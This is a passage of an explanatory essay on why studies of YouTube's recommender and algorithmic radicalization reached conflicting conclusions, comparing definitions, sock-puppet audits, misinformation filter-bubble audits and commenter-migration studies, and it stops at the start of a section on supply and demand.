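# Why Studies of Algorithmic Radicalization Disagreed, and What They Teach the Evaluation of AI Influence

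## The radicalization claim and the terms needed to test it

Algorithmic radicalization is the hypothesis that the software that picks content for an online platform's users gradually draws some of them towards extreme views. It became a public controversy in 2018, and most of the argument was about YouTube. Over the following years, researchers tested the hypothesis with automated accounts, records of real people's browsing, audits with real users, and randomized experiments. Their conclusions seemed to contradict one another. Much the same measurement problem has since come up with chatbots.

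### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items a platform shows each user, usually based on that user's past behaviour. YouTube's recommendations appear mainly on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside the current video. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube explained that its system compares a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers and suggests videos those viewers watched. For example, someone who likes tennis videos may be shown jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. The system adds the viewer's response, whether a click or no click, to the history it uses to make the next recommendations. With autoplay on, which is the default, the next video starts without a click.

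YouTube once judged recommendations mainly by clicks. In 2012 it added watch time after noticing that people clicked on misleading titles and then left, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated them.

The share of viewing that this loop accounts for is hard to determine. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) cites the company's figure of 70% of watch time. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) gives 30% of video views. The figures could both be right because watch time and views are different quantities.

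### The charge against YouTube

The best-known version of the claim comes from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in a New York Times essay of March 2018, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". During the 2016 presidential campaign she had watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube to check some quotations, and the site began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened another account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and was soon getting left-leaning conspiracy videos, including some that blamed the US government for the attacks of 11 September. She saw the same pattern outside politics, where videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

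Tufekci did not think anyone at Google intended this. Google earns more from advertising the longer people watch, and she inferred that the algorithm had learned that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with. She admitted that good data were hard to get. Her evidence was her own trials, the work of Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommender, and a Wall Street Journal investigation done with his help. The investigation found that people who watched fairly mainstream news were often shown far-right or far-left videos. *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018), an article in Fortune, reported her argument and called her trials unscientific, but noted that the Journal had come to similar conclusions.

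Other accounts followed that year. In September the research institute Data & Society published a report on YouTube's right-wing pundits and conspiracy theorists, which the Columbia Journalism Review covered in *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018). In December the Daily Beast told the stories of several young men, including one who started watching video-game tutorials at 15 and ended up in the men's rights movement.

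### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, the flat earth and blatantly false claims about 11 September. The change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site and would begin in the United States. The videos stayed up. People could still find them by searching, and channel subscribers could still get them as recommendations. Up to nine outside evaluators judged each sample video, and YouTube trained models on those judgements to classify the rest.

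YouTube then published two figures for the result. *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that US watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by over 50%. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019) reported an average fall of 70% in US watch time of such content from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels the viewer does not subscribe to. The December figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with the start of the effort in January, and YouTube made more than 30 separate changes over that period.

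Both figures are narrower than they sound. Watch time falls if the system recommends fewer borderline videos, but also if people click on fewer of them or stop watching sooner. The 70% figure excludes subscribers, who are presumably the most interested viewers. A percentage fall also doesn't show how much viewing remains, and The Washington Post pointed out that the company had not released the underlying numbers, such as how much time viewers still spent on these videos. Nieman Lab quoted the June post as reporting a fall in the number of views, but the archived post reports a fall in watch time. Chen and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had independently checked the claims against data on what people did.

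Tufekci was describing the recommendation system as it was before 2019. A researcher who collected recommendations in 2020 was examining a different system, so could neither confirm nor refute what she saw.

### Exposure, choice and effect

The charge combines three claims: YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who were not looking for them (exposure), those people watch them (choice), and watching changes what they believe or how they act (effect). Noah Smith, arguing as a sceptic, made a similar division in *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic* and added that someone would have to show that the viewers were not already interested in such material.

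Each link can hold while the next one fails. Tufekci found Holocaust denial among her recommendations, but instead of being converted, she wrote an essay attacking the company that had recommended it. Most people presumably ignore most of what a platform offers them. Watching a video also doesn't mean being persuaded by it. People watch things out of curiosity or to mock them, and some viewers already agreed with the video before they saw it. Smith describes a friend who was watching alt-right videos in 2018 and later became a radical, but on the far left and through Twitter.

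A person may also reach an extremist video through a search, a subscription or a link on another site, and be persuaded by it. This is a reason to ask why YouTube hosts the video, but it is not an effect of the recommender.

In ordinary use, the first two links are hard to separate because each affects the other. Suppose a viewer's history fills up with right-wing videos. The system may have offered more and more of them, or it may have offered a mixture throughout while the viewer kept choosing the right-wing ones. The history looks the same in both cases. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, a 2022 article on an audit of YouTube, explains this difficulty.

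### Estimands and counterfactuals

A study of any of these links has to specify the exact quantity it is meant to measure, including for whom and compared with what. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that researchers should state it precisely before choosing a statistical model.

Suppose a waiter recommends dessert to all 100 diners one evening. Forty order it, but 35 of them would have ordered it anyway. One observer reports that the waiter pushes dessert on 100% of diners. Another reports that 40% of diners have dessert when he suggests it. A third reports that his suggestions sell five extra desserts per 100 diners. All three reports are correct and consistent with each other, although newspaper headlines could make them seem to conflict. None of the observers has measured whether the diners gained weight.

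The figure of five depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same user under a different condition. In this example, the counterfactual is the same diner at the same table with a waiter who keeps quiet. No one can run the same evening twice, so a researcher needs a stand-in, such as other diners randomly assigned to a silent waiter. The researcher also has to specify the alternative, because the number of extra desserts would be different if the comparison were a waiter who recommends coffee, or a menu with a photograph of cake on it. For YouTube, the comparison might be a site with no recommendations, one that ranks videos by popularity, as YouTube did in 2008, or the system as it ran before 2019. The same recommender could look harmful or harmless depending on which of these it is compared with. The researcher also has to specify whom the effect is measured for,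 since an average over all diners can hide the few for whom one more dessert is dangerous.

### Echo chambers, rabbit holes and pathways

Even researchers who study only exposure have looked for different patterns in it. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) distinguish three patterns in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*.

In an echo chamber, a platform shows users with different politics different content that matches their own views. Brown and colleagues test for this by checking whether recommendations differ with a user's party or watch history. A content rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that resemble what the user is watching now, so they check whether the ideology of the current or recent videos predicts what is recommended next. A radicalization pathway is a series of recommendations that becomes both more extreme and narrower. For example, a series of jogging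 videos is a content rabbit hole. It would resemble a radicalization pathway only if the distances kept getting longer and videos about anything other than running stopped appearing.

Only the last of these patterns matches what Tufekci described. A content rabbit hole is close to what a recommender is built to produce, so finding one on YouTube is not very surprising. A person who starts with cookery gets more cookery, and a person who starts with white nationalism may well get more of that. This is serious if many people start with white nationalism, but it does not move anyone there from cookery.

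Publications define these terms differently. In the 2022 Brookings article, "rabbit hole" meant a journey from varied content to an ideologically extreme echo chamber, which is roughly what the 2026 paper calls a pathway. In *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, the University of Pennsylvania's Computational Social Science Lab uses "rabbit hole" for sequences that grow more extreme and "filter bubble" for a diet of similar content. Chen and colleagues use the strictest definition. They sort channels into types, with "alternative" channels between mainstream and extremist ones. They count a rabbit hole only when a person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, the move is to a more extreme type than before, and the person subscribes to no channel of that type. Clicking from one extremist video to another therefore counts as a content rabbit hole under the 2026 definition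 but not as a rabbit hole under Chen and colleagues' definition.

### Fourteen studies to two

Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed research on whether YouTube's recommender opens pathways to problematic content. They screened 1,187 studies and kept 23, dated from 2013 to 2021. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. But one of those two used data on real people's browsing, which few of the others did, and found no evidence that recommendations were causing the growth of far-right audiences.

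The tally covers many topics besides political extremism. Seven of the studies dealt with extremist content, and the rest included four on videos unsafe for children, three on pseudoscience and two on vaccines. Yesilada and Lewandowsky counted a recommender as facilitating problematic content if it led viewers to such content from a harmless channel or from one problematic video to another. A content rabbit hole alone meets the second criterion. Only two of the 23 studies tested the original charge that recommendations grow more extreme as a viewer follows them, and those two disagreed.

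The 23 teams also measured quantities that could not be averaged. According to the review, one team estimated an 18.8% chance of meeting at least one video from the misogynist "incel" subculture within five recommendations of a harmless starting point. Another found that the most inappropriate content was ten clicks away from children's videos. A third found that 9.2% of its participants had watched a video from an extremist channel. The first figure is a probability along a simulated path, the second is a distance, and the third is a share of people. Yesilada and Lewandowsky decided against a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, because the studies' designs and outcomes varied too much. They also cautioned that the studies examined exposure and that its effects on belief remained unknown.

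Counting verdicts is a poor method even when studies share an estimand, because a large effect in a small sample counts the same as a slight effect in a huge one. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that guides systematic reviews in medicine, McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting by statistical significance unacceptable. Yesilada and Lewandowsky wrote a narrative summary and did not present their totals as a vote, but they assumed that all the studies were of equal quality, and anyone who quotes fourteen to two as a score makes the same assumption.

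A verdict can also depend on which part of the evidence a reader treats as most important. The fourteen include an early report by Chen and colleagues because people who watched extremist or related videos then got more recommendations of the same kind. This can be true even if, as the same researchers concluded in their 2023 article, YouTube's algorithms were not sending people down rabbit holes in 2020.

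Research on echo chambers across social media has the same problem on a larger scale. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, sorted 129 studies and found that 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 offered little or no support. Researchers who mapped who connects with whom online tended to find echo chambers, while those who asked people about everything they read and watched, including newspapers and television, tended not to. More studies using either method would have changed the totals without resolving the disagreement.

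Only four of the 23 teams in the review allowed for personalization, by creating accounts and building up their search and watch histories. Most of the others started from a list of videos or channels and recorded what YouTube recommended to a visitor with no history.

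## Audits with automated accounts

In the simplest audits, researchers record what YouTube recommends to a visitor with no history. In more elaborate audits, they use sock puppets, which are automated accounts or browsers that imitate users, and record what a platform shows them. Because the researchers decide everything a puppet watches, they don't have to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's choices.

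### How an audit works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether YouTube makes different recommendations to people who watch far-right videos and people who watch mainstream news. The researcher sets up two groups of automated browsers with no watch history, called puppets. To give them one, the researcher has one group play a list of far-right videos and the other a list of mainstream news videos. Puppets with such a history are called trained, and puppets without one untrained. Every puppet then opens the same "seed" video, and a program records the recommendations beside it. The program picks one by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first, plays it, records the next set, and continues for perhaps ten or twenty steps. Finally, the researcher labels the recommended videos, by hand or with a classifier, and compares the two groups.

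Both groups of puppets start from the same seed and follow the same rule, so if they run at the same time, a consistent difference between the groups must come from their histories. An audit therefore isolates what the platform offers a puppet with a given history under a given rule. The counterfactual is the same puppet with a different history.

No audit can follow every route through YouTube's recommendations. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) reports at least 40 recommendations for each video. With 40 choices at each step, there are 40 to the power of 10, or about ten quadrillion, possible routes of ten steps. Each route needs its own automated account, because every video watched can change the recommendations that follow. Researchers therefore have to choose a few routes, as well as the watch history,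 the seed video and the labels, and teams have made different choices.

### Recommendations for a visitor with no history

In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) left out the training step. Every day, a program collected the recommendations that YouTube showed to an anonymous visitor with no watch history. The study covered 816 channels, most with over 10,000 subscribers, that devoted more than 30% of their content to US politics or culture. Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer each watched over 60 hours of video to sort the channels into groups such as "Partisan Left", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian".

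Only YouTube knows how often people see a recommendation, so Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated it:

impressions from A to B = (share of A's recommendations that point to B) × (views of A) × 10

The study estimated impressions of video B from video A by multiplying A's views by 10, the number of recommendations counted per view, and by B's share of A's recommendations. If A has 1,000 views and B makes up 5% of its recommendations, the estimate is 500 impressions. The formula assumes that everyone who watched A saw the same recommendations as the anonymous visitor.

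Ledwich and Zaitsev added up these impressions and found that recommendations flowed towards mainstream channels. Of the recommendations on centre and left-leaning mainstream channels, 51% led to other channels in that group, 18.2% to Partisan Left channels and 11% to Partisan Right ones. On the right, Fox News benefited most. White Identitarian and Conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations, and small socialist and social-justice channels were also disadvantaged. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages viewers from visiting radicalizing or extremist content". They found partial support for one of the four versions of the charge they tested, that recommendations keep directing viewers of radical content to similar content.

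Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying YouTube radicalization with his students, objected that the data left out personalization. According to Quartz, he argued that the design rested on a flawed premise because the recommendations were generic, while such algorithms get their power from tailoring recommendations to a particular user. Tubefilter (2019) went further, writing that the algorithm was "literally incapable" of leading an anonymous, logged-out user to increasingly radical content.

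Ledwich and Zaitsev had named anonymity as their main limitation. But they didn't expect a "drastic difference" for logged-in users, because YouTube's engineers had published a description of the algorithm and it would be odd to apply vastly different criteria to the two groups. In a Medium reply to Narayanan, quoted by Quartz, they defended counting recommendations as useful in itself. They also cited "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists who complained that YouTube was sending traffic to Fox News. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Ledwich accused The New York Times of spreading a "myth".

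This reply doesn't answer the objection, because a system can apply the same criteria to everyone and still recommend different videos to different people based on their viewing histories. The complaints don't answer it either, because a conspiracy channel's total traffic could fall even while YouTube recommended the channel more often to its existing fans. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, Sancho McCann rewrote the paper's abstract to cover only new users with no viewing history, and the finding is reasonable with that limit.

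Tubefilter's claim is too strong, however. Even without personalization, recommendations could lead from news to white nationalism step by step if YouTube linked the videos that way. Ledwich and Zaitsev's data are evidence that it mostly didn't in 2019. But the data cover only visitors without a watch history, so they are much weaker evidence about Tufekci's experience, which began after she had watched several Trump rallies. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites Ledwich and Zaitsev's result as suggesting a decline in "rabbit hole" effects, but their data can't show whether rabbit holes declined for people who had a watch history.

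### The 6.3% figure

Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *How over is it?*, also used recommendations without a watch history, but studied videos related to incels ("involuntary celibates") and reached a more alarming conclusion. They collected YouTube links from incel-related forums on Reddit and a random set for comparison, then labelled the videos by searching their transcripts and comments for terms from a list of 200. In autumn 2019 they obtained the top ten recommendations for each video through YouTube's developer interface, which keeps no watch history, and joined the results into a network. A simulated viewer then started at a random video and followed random recommendations for five steps.

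In the comparison network, 6.3% of the walks that started from an unrelated video reached at least one incel-related video. (Yesilada and Lewandowsky quote 18.8% for this kind of walk, which probably comes from an earlier version of the study.) Papadamou and colleagues took the result as a sign that YouTube may actively steer users towards such content.

About 1.5% of the videos in the comparison network were incel-related, so someone who picked five videos from it at random would get at least one about 7% of the time. Following recommendations was no more likely to lead to incel videos than picking at random. The network consists largely of recommended videos, though, so this doesn't show how common incel videos would be on YouTube without a recommender.

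Papadamou and colleagues found that walks starting from an incel-related video met another one 36.5% of the time. In walks where every video so far had been incel-related, the chance that the next one was too rose from 2.1% after one video to 17.7% after five. They concluded that the algorithm recommends more of this content as users watch more of it, but the interface kept no record of what the simulated viewer had watched, so the algorithm could not have been responding to it. A walk that has passed through five incel-related videos in a row has probably reached a part of the network where such videos cluster. This is a content rabbit hole, since the current video predicts the next one. The researchers did not test whether the videos became more extreme, and they noted that a casual viewer was unlikely to end up in a region dominated by incel-related videos.

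### Entering and leaving a misinformation bubble

To find out how a user's history affects recommendations, researchers have to give their automated accounts a history. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an experiment on YouTube, Reddit and Gab that allowed for personalization and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content. A group at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia also asked whether a user who has built up a history of watching misinformation can undo its effect. The group published its first audit in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) and an extended version in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2022).

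In March 2021, researchers ran ten logged-in automated accounts for each of five conspiracy theories. Each account watched 40 videos promoting the theory, for up to 30 minutes each, and then 40 videos debunking it. Along the way, it recorded the recommendations beside each video, the homepage and search results. The researchers labelled 2,914 videos by hand and trained a classifier, which was 82% accurate, to label the rest. They scored promoting videos as +1, neutral ones as 0 and debunking ones as −1, then averaged the scores of the top ten recommendations.

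| Topic | Start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching the promoting videos made recommendations significantly worse for two of the five topics. For 11 September, the share of promoting videos among recommendations rose from 14% to 43%, then fell back to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines, it rose from 2% to 13% and then fell to zero. Search results showed no filter bubble for any topic.

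The worsening is good evidence that watch history affects recommendations, because the puppets were watching promoting videos at both the start and the end of that phase. The recovery is harder to interpret. Srba and colleagues saw recommendations improve suddenly when the puppets watched their first debunking video. Recommendations beside a video depend partly on that video, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of video rather than a change in what YouTube inferred about the viewer.

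The homepage is a better test because no video is playing there. For four topics, the homepage also improved during the debunking phase. For 11 September, it did not improve significantly. Promoting videos rose from 3% of the homepage to 19%, and they still made up 15% after the accounts had watched 40 debunking videos. However, the classifier assigned most of the homepage labels.

Srba and colleagues also compared their results with a mid-2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues. They expected less misinformation because of YouTube's efforts since then, but found no significant difference overall. Recommendations on the moon landing had improved, while those on vaccines had become worse. They couldn't tell how much the algorithm was responsible, because the supply of videos had changed as well. For example, the pandemic had produced many new videos about vaccines, and Lana Del Rey had released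 a song with "Chemtrails" in its title.

### One hundred thousand trained puppets

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger audit focused on politics in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 puppets, each on videos from one of five ideological categories ranging from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 random videos from its category for 30 seconds each. It then recorded its homepage, opened a random seed video from the full set of training videos, and followed the "Up Next" recommendations for 20 steps, as autoplay would.

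To place videos on a political scale, the researchers looked at who shared them on Twitter. They took the people who had tweeted a video and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people sharing a video followed 18 of the right-wing accounts and 2 of the left-wing ones, its slant would be (18 − 2)/20, or +0.8. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and videos at +0.6 or above count as very right. The method can score individual videos on thousands of obscure channels. But it measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how extreme its content is, so an ordinary Republican campaign speech could score close to +1 if only Republicans shared it.

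On the homepage, the puppets mostly got videos that matched their politics. Very-right puppets got a very-right first video 65.5% of the time, and very-left puppets got a very-left one 58.0% of the time. Across all eight videos visible without scrolling, these figures fell to 48.0% and 33.6%. Some recommendations came from the other side: 16.2% of the very-left puppets' top recommendations were right or very right, and 8.3% of the very-right puppets' were left or very left. This is a moderate echo chamber in Brown and colleagues' sense, since puppets with different histories were shown different, like-minded videos. That result is to be expected after 100 political videos from a single side, which is presumably a more uniform history than most people have.

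Haroon and colleagues used the "Up Next" trail to test for radicalization. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one step, but only about 1.3 times after 20. They describe this as an increase deeper in the trail, which is true relative to the start, but the figures don't show a steady climb. For very-left puppets, there was no lasting increase.

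The average slant hardly moved over the trail, going from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. Haroon and colleagues considered these changes statistically significant but too small to matter much. However, each average includes only videos in the puppet's own category. The average for very-right puppets covers only videos between +0.6 and +1, so it had to stay in that range. If YouTube had started sending centre puppets very-right videos, their average would not have moved, because those videos would not have been counted. The averages therefore show that very-right videos did not become much more one-sided along the trail, but not whether moderate puppets stayed among moderate videos.

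Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations of videos from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as "Alt-right", "Conspiracy" and "QAnon". These "problematic" channels made up 1.2% of recommendations after one step and 2.5% after ten, and the share then declined. The decline may be an artefact, since the channels that came up late in the trail were less likely to be on the researchers' lists. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of the puppets received at least one problematic recommendation. The share ranged from 32% of left and centre puppets to 40% of very-right ones.

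The 2.5% and 36.1% figures are compatible because a small chance of a problematic recommendation adds up over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, about a third of viewers would see at least one. How alarming that is depends on whether one such recommendation among many can do harm, which an audit can't measure.

The result also depends on what "problematic" means. The list includes socialists, religious conservatives and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial topics. It also includes "AntiSJW", a category from Ledwich's classification for critics of social-justice activism. In the 2019 version, the two largest channels in that category both belonged to the podcaster Joe Rogan. A rise from 1.2% to 2.5% across this mixture does not necessarily mean a rise in white nationalism.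 Haroon and colleagues similarly describe Papadamou and colleagues' 6.3% as the chance of "problematic recommendations when starting from moderate content", but that figure covered only incel videos, and the starting points were videos unrelated to incels.

Haroon and colleagues suspected that YouTube's algorithm had a right-wing bias. Puppets trained on centre videos got a right or very-right video at the top of the homepage 44.4% of the time and a centre video 30.1% of the time. A smaller set of puppets, trained on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos, also got homepages that leaned heavily to the right. But an audit that Ibrahim and colleagues published the same year found that the algorithm leaned left in the United States.

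### Auditing the audits

Chandio and colleagues noticed that these two teams had maintained their puppets' accounts differently, watched different fractions of each video and chosen different seeds. They changed such decisions one at a time to measure how much each mattered.

Even puppets with identical settings get different recommendations. In preliminary tests, Srba and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same setup shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. So if a logged-in puppet and a logged-out puppet get different videos, the login may not be the cause.

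Chandio and colleagues therefore made two comparisons. The within-group comparison measures how much puppets with identical settings differ, which is the background noise. The across-group comparison measures how much puppets differ when one setting has changed. The effect of the setting is the across-group difference minus the within-group difference. For example, if the average views of recommended videos differ by 1 million between identical puppets and by 3 million between logged-in and logged-out ones, the effect of logging in is 2 million views.

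To make the comparison fair, the researchers timed the puppets so that each reached the same position within seconds of its counterpart, and compared only matching positions. At every position they recorded how popular the recommended videos were, how many channels the videos came from and how similar their descriptions were. They resampled the data a million times to get a 95% interval for each effect, and counted an effect as significant only if the interval excluded zero.

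Each training set contained 32 videos. One set had obscure videos from forums such as those for flat-earthers, and the other had popular videos on the same topics. The seed was either an obscure video with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with over 3.8 million. The results for popularity were as follows:

| What changed | Effect on average views (millions) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, with mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
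| Training set, with obscure seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Seed, with mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, with obscure training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Depth (step 1 or step 10) | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |
| Logged in or using cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Clicking links or loading addresses | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
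| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |

Overall, the single seed video mattered more than the 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever the user watched last, which fits the sudden change that Srba and colleagues saw after the first debunking video. It also suggests that two teams with identically trained puppets could reach different conclusions just by opening different seed videos. However, the training set still had a clear effect, and Chandio and colleagues used only one seed of each type, so the exact ratio might not hold for other videos.

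Depth made the largest difference. Recommendations at the tenth step had less than half as many views on average as those at the first. Channel diversity also fell, from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels at the first step to about 9 at the tenth. This is evidence of the narrowing that a radicalization pathway requires, but Chandio and colleagues did not measure how extreme the recommendations were.

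Logging in, clicking and watching more of each video made no significant difference. This supports the method of Haroon and colleagues, whose puppets were not signed in and watched only 30 seconds of each training video. It also clarifies the dispute over Ledwich and Zaitsev. A browser that keeps its cookies can apparently get personalized recommendations without an account, although Tufekci had mocked anyone who studied recommendation algorithms "without being logged in". The more relevant limitation of Ledwich and Zaitsev's study was that their visitor had no viewing history.

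These null results are weaker than they sound, because each setting was tested with only a handful of puppet runs. The interval for the effect of logging in extends to 0.99 million views, so logging in could matter as much as changing the training set did under a mainstream seed (0.84 million views). The effect of watch time is even more uncertain. Chandio and colleagues also tested these shortcuts only with mainstream training videos and a mainstream seed. Watching 10% of a video might be enough to reproduce the popularity of YouTube's next recommendations but not how often it recommends extremists.

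### From puppets to people

A puppet follows its rule whatever the next video is. A person watching cookery videos who is recommended a conspiracy theory video may well choose something else, and YouTube can then learn from that choice. Chandio and colleagues describe a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) in which users who blindly followed the next recommendation met more and more niche content, but users who chose according to their own preferences did not. The blind rule is a fair imitation of someone who falls asleep with autoplay on. For anyone else, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, their audit shows what would happen if people followed the recommendations, and they had no data on whether people do. Later researchers have tried to make the puppets more lifelike by having bots copy real people's histories or language models choose what to watch.

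The puppets also can't show any effect on belief, because they have no beliefs. The number of puppets that encounter some kind of content is not an estimate of the number of people who do. Haroon and colleagues write that problematic recommendations reached 36.1% of "users", but these were puppets, and the researchers had decided how many of them would have very right-wing viewing histories. Converting the figure into a share of YouTube's audience would require knowing how many people have a history like each puppet's and how often they let 20 recommendations play in a row.

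## Studies of what real users watched

Researchers can study what real viewers chose to watch through public comments, which anyone can collect, or through private browsing histories, which are available only from people who agree to share them. Both kinds of record replace the puppet's fixed rule with actual behaviour. But the researcher no longer controls what anyone watches, so the recommender's influence is again mixed with the viewer's own taste.

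### Following commenters from channel to channel

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used comments to test whether people move from milder political channels to white nationalist ones. They sorted 281 channels into three communities. The 84 "alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The people behind the 112 "alt-lite" channels denied being white supremacists but often flirted with the same ideas. The other 85 channels belonged to the Intellectual Dark Web. The researchers added 68 popular media channels for comparison. Together, the 349 channels had published 330,925 videos, which had received 72 million comments from almost 6 million accounts.

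Ribeiro and colleagues identified accounts that had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels in a given period, then looked for comments from the same accounts on alt-right videos in later years. In 2017, 1,251,674 accounts fitted that description. The researchers could still follow 619,501 of them in 2018, and 74,534 of those (12%) had by then commented on an alt-right video, compared with 3.6% of the people who had started on media channels. Working backwards, the researchers traced roughly 40% of the alt-right commenters of 2018 to people who had once commented only in the two milder communities. They called this strong evidence of radicalization among YouTube's users.

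The 12% is a percentage of only the users the researchers could still track. The figure falls to 6% when everyone in the original group is counted, and nobody knows whether the missing half stopped watching or only stopped commenting.

An appendix to the paper follows people in the opposite direction. Of those who had commented only on alt-right channels in 2017 and were still commenting a year later, 45% had commented on an alt-lite channel and 54% on a media channel. These percentages are much higher than 12%, but that doesn't mean people were mostly becoming more moderate. Alt-lite channels received almost eight times as many comments as alt-right ones in 2018, so anyone who comments widely is more likely to comment on one. More people went towards the alt-right in absolute numbers, largely because far more people had started elsewhere. The figures for both directions show only that people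 commented on new channels, not that they left their old ones.

### What a comment can't reveal

Commenters are not typical viewers, but Ribeiro and colleagues defended using them as a proxy, partly because extreme videos attract so many comments. They reported nearly one comment for every five views on alt-right channels in 2018. The yearly totals in their appendix, however, give about one for every 39 views, compared with one for every 219 on media channels, so even on alt-right channels the great majority of views produced no comment. The researchers also read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video. This is good evidence that the commenters were mostly sympathizers, but it doesn't show that they were representative of viewers who didn't comment.

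People may also watch for years before they first comment. Someone who had watched white nationalist videos since 2015 and first commented in 2018 would count as a new arrival in 2018. Comments on alt-right channels more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, from 1.3 million to 2.7 million, while each year's videos received a little over 100 million views. The 2018 videos had had less time to gather views, but some of the apparent growth in the audience may still have been an increase in commenting. The researchers also labelled whole channels rather than single videos, although channels changed over time. The Golden One, one of the most-viewed alt-right channels, began with videos about exercise and video games.

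Even if all 74,534 people really were new to alt-right videos, their comments would look the same whatever led them there. YouTube may have recommended the videos. A favourite host may have introduced viewers to a more extreme guest. Joe Rogan, for example, interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A friend may have sent a link, or the 2016 election may have changed what people wanted to watch.

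Ribeiro and colleagues collected recommendations separately, between May and July 2019, without logging in. They recorded the videos that YouTube recommended beside each video and the "related channels" it listed on each channel's page. Neither kind of recommendation led directly from a media channel to an alt-right channel. From alt-lite channels, 3.4% of channel recommendations and 0.13% of video recommendations went to the alt-right. A simulated visitor who started at an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the chance was about 0.05%, even though the simulation left out the more than three-quarters of real recommendations that led to channels outside the study.

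These results are weak evidence about what caused commenters to move. The recommendations date from 2019, after YouTube had announced its change, while the comments go back to 2006. The route that most often led to the alt-right was through related channels, which are a minor feature of the site. The paper's claims were cautious on these points, but it still became known as a study of recommendations. In a blog post, *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, Ribeiro (2019) complained that people kept presenting it as a study of "the algorithm" when its findings had more to do with the migration of users. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) still describe it that way in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a study of Twitter, which credits the paper with having traced video recommendations to chart radicalization pathways.

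Ribeiro also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that the algorithm was harmless. The study failed to show that the algorithm had built the alt-right's audience, but it covered only a couple of months of unpersonalized recommendations.

### Supply and demand

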